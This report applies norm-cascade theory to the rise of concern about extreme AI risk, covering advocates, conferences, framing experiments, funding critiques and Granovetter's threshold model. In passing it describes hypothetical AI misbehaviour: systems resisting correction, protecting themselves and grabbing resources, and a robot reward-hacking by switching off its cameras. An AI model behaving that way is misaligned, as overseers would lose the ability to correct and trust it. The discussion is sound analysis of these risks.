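# Concern about AI risk as a norm cascade: entrepreneurs, tipping points and internalization

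## What is a norm cascade, and what would count as one for AI risk?

A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a standard of behavior through a group, after a slow period in which advocates win converts one by one. Political scientists have used the idea to explain the spread of women's suffrage and of the laws of war. *Social Norms and Social Roles* (Sunstein, 1996) introduced the term, along with "norm entrepreneur" for a person who sets out to change a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gave the idea its best-known form, describing the life of an international norm in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. The same stages can describe the recent history of concern about extreme risks from artificial intelligence. A few small organizations voiced this concern in the 2010s, and company heads and governments now voice it too.

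Extreme AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or a great pandemic, up to and including human extinction. People who worry about it mostly have two routes in mind. Someone could use a capable system to do harm they couldn't do before, such as designing a pathogen. Or developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals they never intended and plans well enough to resist correction. Neither has happened on that scale, so the case rests on reasoning about future systems and on tests of present ones, and many people reject it. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, distinguish those who stress catastrophe from "accelerationists", who want the technology unleashed, and from critical scholars, who put the harms of present systems first.

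### What a norm is, and how to find one

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The identity matters because the same act can be proper for one kind of actor and improper for another. Sunstein remarks that a waiter who treated his patrons the way he treats his friends would probably not keep his job for long. The word "appropriate" matters more, because it separates a norm from a mere regularity. People think they ought to follow a norm, and they judge one another by it. Most AI companies buy their chips from the same few suppliers, but this is only a regularity, because nobody thinks worse of a company that designs its own.

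Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. People who promote a norm consider it good, whatever others think of it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of slavery, which slaveholders and many people who held no slaves thought appropriate, and which could not have lasted without that belief. So one can ask whether "AI companies should slow down" has become a norm without deciding whether they should.

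A norm can only be observed indirectly, through how people react and what they feel obliged to explain. People disapprove of breaches, and they praise compliance unless the norm is so settled that compliance draws no reaction. Excuses are especially useful evidence. When American officials explained why they had to keep using landmines in South Korea, they were refusing to follow the new norm against mines, but their explanation showed that they recognized it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that without the norm, the officials would have had nothing to justify.

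This way of detecting norms separates the norm from the behavior it is supposed to explain. It would be circular to count compliance as proof of a norm and then cite the norm to explain the compliance. Sunstein gives the example of an invented Californian, John Jones, who finds recycling irritating and does not do it, but is mildly embarrassed about not recycling and favors making it mandatory. His embarrassment is evidence that the norm exists, even though he does not follow it. Likewise, an AI company that skips a promised safety test and then apologizes has given evidence of the norm while failing to comply with it. A company that runs the test only because its customers want a reliable product has complied, but its conduct is not evidence of a norm.

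### The three stages

The emergence of a norm depends on norm entrepreneurs. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the rule that armies must spare medical personnel to the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who lived through the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war. Such entrepreneurs persuade people mainly by framing a problem, giving it a name and a dramatic form so that others begin to talk about it in the same terms. They always have to contend with older norms about what is proper. In AI, the obvious rival norms are open publication among scientists and shipping early among start-ups. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain entrepreneurs' motives without reference to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, though they add that many act in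 what they have newly come to see as their own interest.

Entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform, the body through which they act. Some platforms exist only to promote the norm, while others have different purposes that affect which norms they can promote. At the World Bank, many staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

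The second stage begins at a tipping point, when a critical mass of actors has adopted the norm. How large that mass must be, and whose adoption counts most, is a separate question. In the case of women's suffrage, only twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention, and all of them did so under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, and countries now adopted suffrage even without domestic pressure. Some scholars call this contagion. Finnemore and Sikkink find that metaphor too passive and call it socialization, because governments, international organizations and campaigners actively push the remaining countries to adopt the norm, using praise, censure and sometimes material rewards or sanctions.

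The article offers three motives for a government to give in to such pressure and accept a norm it had opposed. The first is legitimation. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, so a bad reputation abroad can weaken its hold on power at home. The second is conformity, where a government does what its peers do to show that it belongs among them. The third is esteem, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. These motives are hard to tell apart in practice, but they probably differ in how long they keep a government following the norm, because a leader who cares only about legitimation has little reason to comply once no one is watching.

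In the last stage, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Compliance becomes almost automatic, which makes the norm powerful but hard to see, because nobody bothers to defend it. Professions do much to instill norms. Medical schools train doctors to value life above all else, and as professionals fill government offices, they bring their norms with them. Repetition also helps, since what people do often enough becomes habit.

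| Stage | Actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and their organizational platforms | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organizations, networks of campaigners | Legitimation, conformity, esteem | Socialization by praise, censure and example |
| Internalization | Professions and the bureaucracies they staff | Hardly any conscious motive | Professional training, repetition, habit |

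Finnemore and Sikkink write that completing the cycle "is not an inevitable process", and many new norms never reach a tipping point. Their example is temperance, which never did, although many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol with similar methods. A promising start for the AI campaign is therefore weak evidence about how it will end. Later critics add that the model gives too small a role to people who resist new norms.

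### Why concern is not yet a norm

The belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may be true and widespread, but it is not a norm, because nobody can comply with it or break it. In *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) says a norm has three parts: a sense of "oughtness", a defined actor, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. A community must share the norm, and it must be specific enough for people to identify a violator. Nearly everyone agrees that it is terrible for children to go hungry, for example, but they don't agree on who must do what about it. Jurkovich therefore calls this shared view a moral principle and not a norm. She argues that campaigns to shame people over hunger so often fail because the campaigners have nobody in particular to shame.

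Much public talk about AI risk calls for action without specifying who should do what. In May 2023, a large group of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement names neither an actor nor an action, so a company could sign it and then release an untested model without contradicting it.

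The difference affects what counts as evidence. A survey showing that more researchers are worried measures the spread of a belief, and every researcher could be worried before any norm existed. Conversely, a company whose leaders think the danger is fanciful may still publish a safety policy because its rivals do. Law is also distinct from norms. Treaties make states responsible for their people's right to food, but Jurkovich denies that such a norm follows from them. Concern still matters because it is the reason norm entrepreneurs give when asked why a company should bother.

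### Four candidate norms

For concern to become norms, someone has to state who should do what, and "AI safety" is too broad a label to specify that. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against discussing "sovereignty" or "slavery" as though each were one norm, when each was a collection of norms and practices that changed over time. Most of what campaigners ask of AI developers falls into four categories, which are this report's own and could be drawn differently.

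- Test for dangerous abilities before release. Before a company puts out a new model, it has biologists check whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen.
- Publish a safety policy, often called a safety framework. A company posts a document that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and commits it, for instance, to tighter security if a model turns out to be a skilled hacker.
- Admit outside scrutiny. A company lets independent evaluators examine an unreleased model and publish what they find, including what it would have preferred to keep quiet.
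- Slow down when safeguards lag, which people in the field call pacing. A company puts off training a more capable model because it cannot yet reliably catch misbehavior in the one it has.

Each of these specifies an actor and an action, so each could be a norm in Jurkovich's sense. Some require much more of a company than others. Publishing a document is easy. Testing takes time and specialist staff, and outside scrutiny means giving up some secrecy and some control over the company's reputation. A company that adopts pacing could lose its lead, and if its rivals don't slow down too, the sacrifice may do little for safety.

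The norms also vary in clarity. Scholars whose work Finnemore and Sikkink review argue that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous ones. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy. Whether its safeguards "lag" is a matter of judgment, and the people best placed to judge work for the company, so violations of the pacing norm would be hard to identify and easy to excuse. For both reasons, one would expect the norm of publishing a policy to be further along than the norm of slowing down. All four norms could also be at different stages in the same year, and progress on a norm that is easy to follow is poor evidence of progress on harder ones.

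### From states to researchers and companies

Finnemore and Sikkink built their model for states and acknowledge that limit, so applying it to researchers and companies is an extension. No known published study applies all three stages to extreme AI risk. The closest is a short passage in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which describes the stages and suggests that a norm against using language models for propaganda would need its own entrepreneurs. Sweijs, in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, covers the related subject of military AI, where the actors are mostly states.

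Applying the norm cascade model beyond relations between states has some support. Finnemore and Sikkink note that legal scholars had found entrepreneurs and cascades inside single countries, and they cite a study of how Southern gentlemen in the United States gave up dueling. In a footnote, they acknowledge that environmental activists sometimes bypass governments and press companies directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell packaging. Martinsson's World Bank discussion paper *Global Norms* (2011) quotes a definition under which global norms can apply to "nonstate actors of various kinds". This definition offers limited support, because under it states and intergovernmental organizations accept the norm, whereas AI companies have written many of their standards for themselves.

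The extension to researchers is fairly easy. Conformity and esteem are facts about individual psychology, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is difficult to generalize from individuals to states, but researchers are individuals. Sunstein wrote about individuals from the start, and his mechanism is a little different. People often hide what they think to avoid a social penalty, which later sections call preference falsification. When a few speak up, the penalty shrinks for the next person, and publicly expressed opinion can swing quickly even if private opinion has hardly changed. A field where people once smiled at talk of AI catastrophe is a natural place to look for this.

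The four candidate norms, however, apply to companies, and a university scientist has no frontier model to hold back. Researchers can still express approval and disapproval and, as members of a profession, teach their students to do the same. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* describes one case. After the release of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum, several AI researchers signed an open letter of condemnation, citing the lack of community norms for responsible development and deployment. The letter is evidence that people were trying to build a norm that, by the signatories' own account, did not yet exist.

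Companies fit the model less well than states do. The world has nearly two hundred states but only a handful of frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most capable general models, so a single holdout matters far more among the companies. A company's legitimacy depends on customers, staff, investors and regulators instead of citizens. Companies, unlike states, are also subject to a government. If a legislature orders them to publish safety policies and they obey, their obedience is little evidence of a norm among them. What they do beyond the law, or in places the law does not reach, would be better evidence. Some of these companies were also co-founded by early advocates of caution, so the persuaders and those they are trying to persuade belong to the same organization. Like the World Bank, such a company has other business, which probably influences the norms it promotes.

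Commercial pressure can also undermine a norm in the last stage, internalization. Finnemore and Sikkink treat habit as a force that entrenches norms, but it can entrench violations too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title phrase from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. An organization can come to break a safety rule routinely without anyone deciding that it should. Staff under pressure to deliver skip a step, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions skipping it is normal and anyone who asks for caution has to justify it. Division of labor makes this worse, because the people who know about the lapse may be unable to stop it. Older industries had decades, and often accidents, to help them develop safety norms, while AI developers are writing their standards as they deploy.

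A norm cascade may be too slow for AI. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, argues that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. If he is right, a standard could go out of date before enough companies adopt it, because a test designed for one generation of models may miss what matters in the next.

A norm cascade among AI companies would show signs that an outsider could check. Late adopters would join quickly, without a campaign aimed at each of them. Companies that held out would face criticism from their peers, and a company caught breaking the norm would make excuses, where it might once have denied that the norm applied to it. Rapid adoption counts as a cascade only if later companies adopted the policy because earlier ones had. Ten companies might instead adopt the same policy in one year because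 a new law required it, or because a new AI model alarmed each of them separately.

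## Who made AI risk a respectable concern, and by what means?

In 2000, hardly any respected computer scientists publicly worried that AI might destroy humanity. By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, were warning the public about it. A small number of advocates brought about this change by winning over established scientists, restating the danger in terms engineers could work with, and using donors' money to create jobs for people who shared their concern.

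### The early writers and their first allies

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote mostly online, for programmers and students, and gave AI risk much of its early vocabulary. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had a more respectable platform as director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The early writers published their main ideas when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results, as AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out.

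Their argument had two premises. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have a terrible goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and protect itself, because both help it reach that goal. Bostrom imagined an AI with the harmless task of making exactly one million paper clips. It can never be certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. The essay in AI Frontiers treats parts of this as dated, since language models learn by imitating people and don't behave like single-minded maximizers, though newer training methods that reward correct answers may bring some of the danger back. Because the argument did not depend on any particular technology, its proponents could make it decades ahead of time and skeptics could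 call it science fiction.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience, including technology executives. It also gave cautious academics a source they could cite without embarrassment, because it was a book by an Oxford professor rather than a blog.

Eminent people from other fields were among the first to publicly support concern about AI risk. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) begins this phase in 2012, when the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In April 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI together with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

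Russell mattered most to AI researchers because he had co-written the textbook from which many of them had learned the field, so they couldn't say he didn't know it, as they could of a physicist. In August 2016 he gained his own platform, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts it among the research groups that the AI community itself set up, which shows how far the subject had moved from its origins outside the universities.

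### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tegmark, who teaches at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Tallinn and several others. Its audience was the people who build AI, and its first conference, in San Juan in January 2015, brought them together with people who feared what they were building. Eleven scientists and company researchers organized the program, including Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and research directors from Google and Microsoft.

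The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) led up to the awkward subject gradually. The first afternoon covered jobs and the economy, and the next morning covered how and when anyone might build human-level AI. A session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed, about whether an AI could improve itself faster and faster. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk were among the speakers, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with a founder of DeepMind. The organizers kept the press out, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission.

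Sunstein's account of hidden opinion suggests why the privacy could have mattered. Professors with private worries could admit them without being reported in the press, and could find out how many colleagues felt the same. This remains an inference, because the privacy rule also meant that there was no public record of who changed their mind.

The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was deliberately mild. It contains neither "extinction" nor "superintelligence". The signatories call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", a goal few engineers would dispute. When CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on January 11, just over 70 researchers had signed it, including the president of the main American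 association of AI scientists. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the head of Nvidia and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

LeCun later became one of the best-known skeptics of extinction risk, so a signature from 2015 is poor evidence that the signer feared a catastrophe. The letter made "AI safety" a subject that a respectable researcher could publicly support. Four days after the announcement, Musk promised $10 million for research grants along the letter's lines, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quoted him as explaining that "AI safety is important". The Future of Life Institute would run the program, and researchers who had just endorsed the subject could now apply for money to study it.

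### A research agenda without the apocalypse

The next step was to give those researchers problems to work on. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the danger as a matter of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Three of the six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley, had been in Puerto Rico as graduate students. The paper noted that public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents. It argued that such speculation tended to lack precision and that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

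They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray phone, but can't ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping methods, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
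- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

For each problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that researchers could start immediately with existing systems. To prevent side effects, they suggested penalizing the robot for changing its surroundings. They showed that the simplest version fails because a robot penalized for any change will also try to stop people from changing things. A student could work on such a problem and publish the result without holding any opinion on whether AI threatens human survival.

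*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda, from which much later work on controlling and inspecting AI systems grew. The agenda was attractive because researchers could work on it without fearing catastrophe. For the same reason, the field's growth does not show that the fear spread at the same rate.

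### Asilomar, and an older example of restraint

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. About 150 people attended, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director was there. This time the organizers wanted an agreed text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they collected existing proposals, surveyed the participants beforehand, had small groups rewrite the draft, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

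Here the signatories went further than in 2015. The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern the long term. One requires planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and another requires strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. Even some signers had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that scientists should not assume an upper limit on AI's abilities but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was imminent. He called that a distraction from nearer problems and worried more about lost jobs.

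Most of the 23 principles were still too vague to be norms by Jurkovich's test, because they did not specify who must do what. The closest was the principle that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The list included no principle that a company should test a model before release or publish a safety policy.

The location was part of the argument, because norm entrepreneurs often present a new norm as an extension of one that people already accept, and Asilomar stood for a famous act of restraint by scientists. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* relates that they asked colleagues to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance genes,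 and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The following February, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar and worked out conditions for resuming, which became the basis of federal rules for funded research in 1976. To an AI researcher in 2017, the name suggested that good scientists had worried about their own inventions before, and that doing so had not ended their field.

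Advocates had checked whether the story was true. MIRI (2015) published a study by its researcher Katja Grace, who found that the conference seemed to have improved general laboratory safety, and had plausibly averted regulation and kept scientists on better terms with the public. But the specific dangers that prompted it turned out to be practically nonexistent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. Those dangers were also thought to be fairly immediate, whereas those of AI were expected to come later.

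Berg saw another difference, which Quartz reported in an article on what AI developers could learn from 1975. In the 1970s, he wrote, most scientists in his field worked for public institutions and could meet and speak their minds, while most AI scientists work for companies. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the model itself, arguing that it lets the people who stand to profit from a technology define its risks while the public waits for the experts' verdict. They note that when some of the original organizers met again in 2000, the participants concluded that the approach no longer suited genetics, because commercial interests had grown too strong and opinion too divided.

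The analogy therefore promoted expert self-regulation as well as restraint. It was also selective, because the AI principles drew on the prestige of the 1974 letter but lacked its precision. The letter told specific people to stop doing two specific things, as a norm must. Blue and Hogan observe that the order also differed. Biologists paused first and then met to write rules, whereas the institute published principles in 2017 and called for a pause six years later.

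### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio had both signed the mild letter of 2015, and Bengio had also endorsed the Asilomar principles. In 2023 they began to speak of catastrophe in their own names. Hinton left Google that May so that he could talk freely. Most norm entrepreneurs gain an audience by joining or founding an organization, but Hinton's reputation was enough to get him into the press, and leaving Google helped him reach the general public. He has not softened since, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor.

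Bengio has addressed governments through the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and in which a large group of scientists summarize the evidence on AI's risks. At a session with digital ministers on the 2026 edition, he singled out AI agents that work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet. According to the session summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, the report's writers deliberately refrain from recommending policies. Bengio can therefore use the report to spread concern about AI's risks, but not to argue for particular policies.

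Together they refuted the objection that only people who didn't understand AI were afraid of it. The open letters of 2023 relied heavily on their names.

### Three ways to describe the danger

Advocates have described the same risk in at least three ways, each suited to a different audience. Extinction, the frame of Bostrom's book, gets attention and makes a drastic step such as a halt seem proportionate. Engineering safety, the frame of *Concrete Problems*, appeals to researchers and leads naturally to testing. In the national security frame, a capable model could help an enemy build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, which gives officials a reason to act even if they have no view about machines escaping control.

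Critics of framing AI as an extinction risk say that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments during 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would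 matter.

The doom headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, readers of the doom headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

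This is good evidence against a simple version of the criticism, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and catastrophe uses it up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which the experiments could not test. A regulator with twenty staff has to choose between problems that a survey participant can worry about at the same time.

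Whether the extinction frame moves anyone to act is a separate dispute. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it mostly doesn't, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an unprecedented event with their own lives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of eighteen and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, and last or second-last for most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that the national security frame reaches people the other two miss.

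The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would act on them by, say, writing to a legislator. Still, the finding is awkward for the researchers, who say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others to act. They suggest that such people are unusual, which would explain how one frame could attract a small and very committed movement and then fail with the public.

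Other advocates think the public has simply not heard the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, had begun paying popular video makers. An episode it sponsored of the science program *SciShow* drew 1.8 million views. Views measure attention, though, which warnings about extinction have not lacked. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that the 2023 extinction statement attracted a great deal of it, but found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

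A frame that doesn't interest the public may be good enough to spread norms among AI researchers and companies, since the people to persuade are few and well informed. Such a frame is a bigger handicap with elected governments.

### Money and jobs

Advocates could concentrate on a small elite because donors paid for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer put their spending at hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade. The money went to grants and to nonprofit groups that tried to convince leading institutions of the danger. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

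Much of this money came through effective altruism, a movement that began around Oxford and encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much good as they can. Many of its members came to believe that preventing human extinction does the most good, because it protects everyone who might live in the future. Students who accepted this argument had a reason to change careers, and the movement's organizations helped them with career advice, online forums, prize competitions and fellowships. People they helped went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

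Finnemore and Sikkink describe a similar method in the campaign to clean up the Mediterranean. Ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. People in such posts write the institution's memos and hire its recruits, so they no longer have to persuade it from outside.

Some advocates went further and founded AI companies. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later co-founded Anthropic. A company gave them a stronger platform than any nonprofit could, since it could adopt a safety practice itself and challenge rivals to follow. It also gave them investors and a reason to prefer norms compatible with the company's growth.

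### The charge of a manufactured consensus

To critics, this looks more like a small network paying for a conclusion than a scientific community reaching one. An investigation by The Logic (2023) called that year's open letters part of "a coordinated and well-funded global effort". It opens with Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed one letter and then received an email from Tegmark with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The subject line appeals to esteem, a motive that Finnemore and Sikkink include in their account of how norms spread.

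*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism, the project of improving humans through technology. It adds that companies designed the resulting safety policies internally, without democratic deliberation. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues were more measured in their ethnographic study of the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to describe a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has outsized influence on policy, and whose members risk thinking alike.

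One reply disputes the description of the AI safety community. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, grants that the community has roots in effective altruism but says it has since drawn in people from many countries and professions, including AI developers who would lose money under strict rules. Frazier directs a Center for Law and AI Risk, so he is defending a community close to his own work. The other reply is that the origin of a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday, applies the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before one can safely ignore it.

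The second reply seems right, but only in part. Small, organized and well-connected groups also started the Red Cross and the campaign for women's suffrage, and few people think worse of those norms for it. But the criticism still affects how one should count support. If a thousand people sign a letter after the same fellowships, forums and funders have shaped their views, their signatures amount to far fewer than a thousand independent judgments. Hinton and Bengio are the strongest counterexamples, since both were eminent researchers long before this network had anything to offer them.

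### Altruism, conviction or interest

Finnemore and Sikkink reserve "altruism" for action that benefits others at the risk of significant harm to oneself. Few of the people in this story clearly meet that standard. Hinton gave up a post at Google, but he was 75 and had already had a celebrated career, so he risked little by leaving. Conviction better describes the early writers' motive. Yudkowsky spent years on the subject when it brought little money and some ridicule.

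Critics prefer to explain concern about AI risk by self-interest. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to bad news by calling for more research. He argues that the AI industry floods public debate with future risks to escape regulation of present ones. This does not explain where the concern came from, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making their case before there was such an industry to protect. It could still explain why some executives later welcomed the subject.

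The theory's third possibility, that people redefine their interests, is the most plausible for the founders of AI companies. The Red Cross persuaded generals that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Similarly, these founders concluded that if someone was going to build powerful AI, it should be people who worried about it, so caution became a reason to pursue their ambitions. They may well believe this sincerely, but it also allowed them to build their companies.

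Paul Christiano's career shows how hard it is to separate the motives. He attended the Puerto Rico conference as a student, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. In September 2026, Semafor reported, he warned of a "meaningful risk" that humans would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and said most people could die. In the same announcement, he said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

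## How do tipping points work, and can one be recognized?

Yudkowsky, Tegmark and the other early advocates won their allies one at a time. Whether everyone else is then easier to win over depends largely on how many others each person needs to see join first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) turned this idea into a short mathematical model that explains how a group can ignore a cause for years and then take it up within months.

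### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Granovetter studied choices between two options where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one. His main example was a riot, where a lone rioter is more likely to be arrested than one in a large crowd. A person's threshold is the share of the group he must see join before he joins himself. An instigator has a threshold of zero, and a cautious citizen might have one of 80 or 90 percent. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, such as timidity and indifference. Granovetter thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, birth control in Korean villages and leaving a boring lecture. It also fits signing a public warning about AI, since the first signer risks much more ridicule than the five-hundredth.

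Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by round t. By the next round, everyone with a threshold of r(t) or lower will have joined, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when a round adds nobody, which happens when the share r satisfies r = F(r). Mathematicians call such a share a fixed point of F.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two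 rioters.

| Rioters so far | Next round, if thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Next round, if thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | **1 (stops)** |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

The two crowds have 99 people in common, and the hundredth differs only slightly. Yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe one crowd as radicals on a rampage and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He concluded that inferring what individuals think from what their group does is risky. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. If he is right, many AI researchers may have worried about catastrophe in the years when few said so publicly, and a rush of signatures may not mean that many have changed their minds.

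The example also shows what norm entrepreneurs can achieve. The crowd with the gap is stuck at one rioter, but if a campaigner persuades any second person to join, the growing crowd reaches everyone else's threshold in turn and all 100 riot. The campaigner has to work to recruit new members only until the crowd reaches its tipping point, which here is two rioters.

In a more realistic crowd, most thresholds lie near the average. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread. Below a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot stalled at six people or fewer. Just above it, nearly everyone joined, even though the average threshold was still 25. The wider spread had added a few more bold people, which was enough to keep the riot growing. With a standard deviation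 of 10, his formula has the riot stalling at about one person. But if something else pushed the number of rioters past about 14, it would keep growing until almost everyone had joined.

Luck matters too, especially in small groups. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose residents' thresholds were spread evenly. About half of those crowds would stop at no rioters or one, because they happened to lack an instigator or the person who would have followed him. There are far fewer than 100 frontier AI companies, so the lack of one early mover could hold back several that would have been willing to go second or third.

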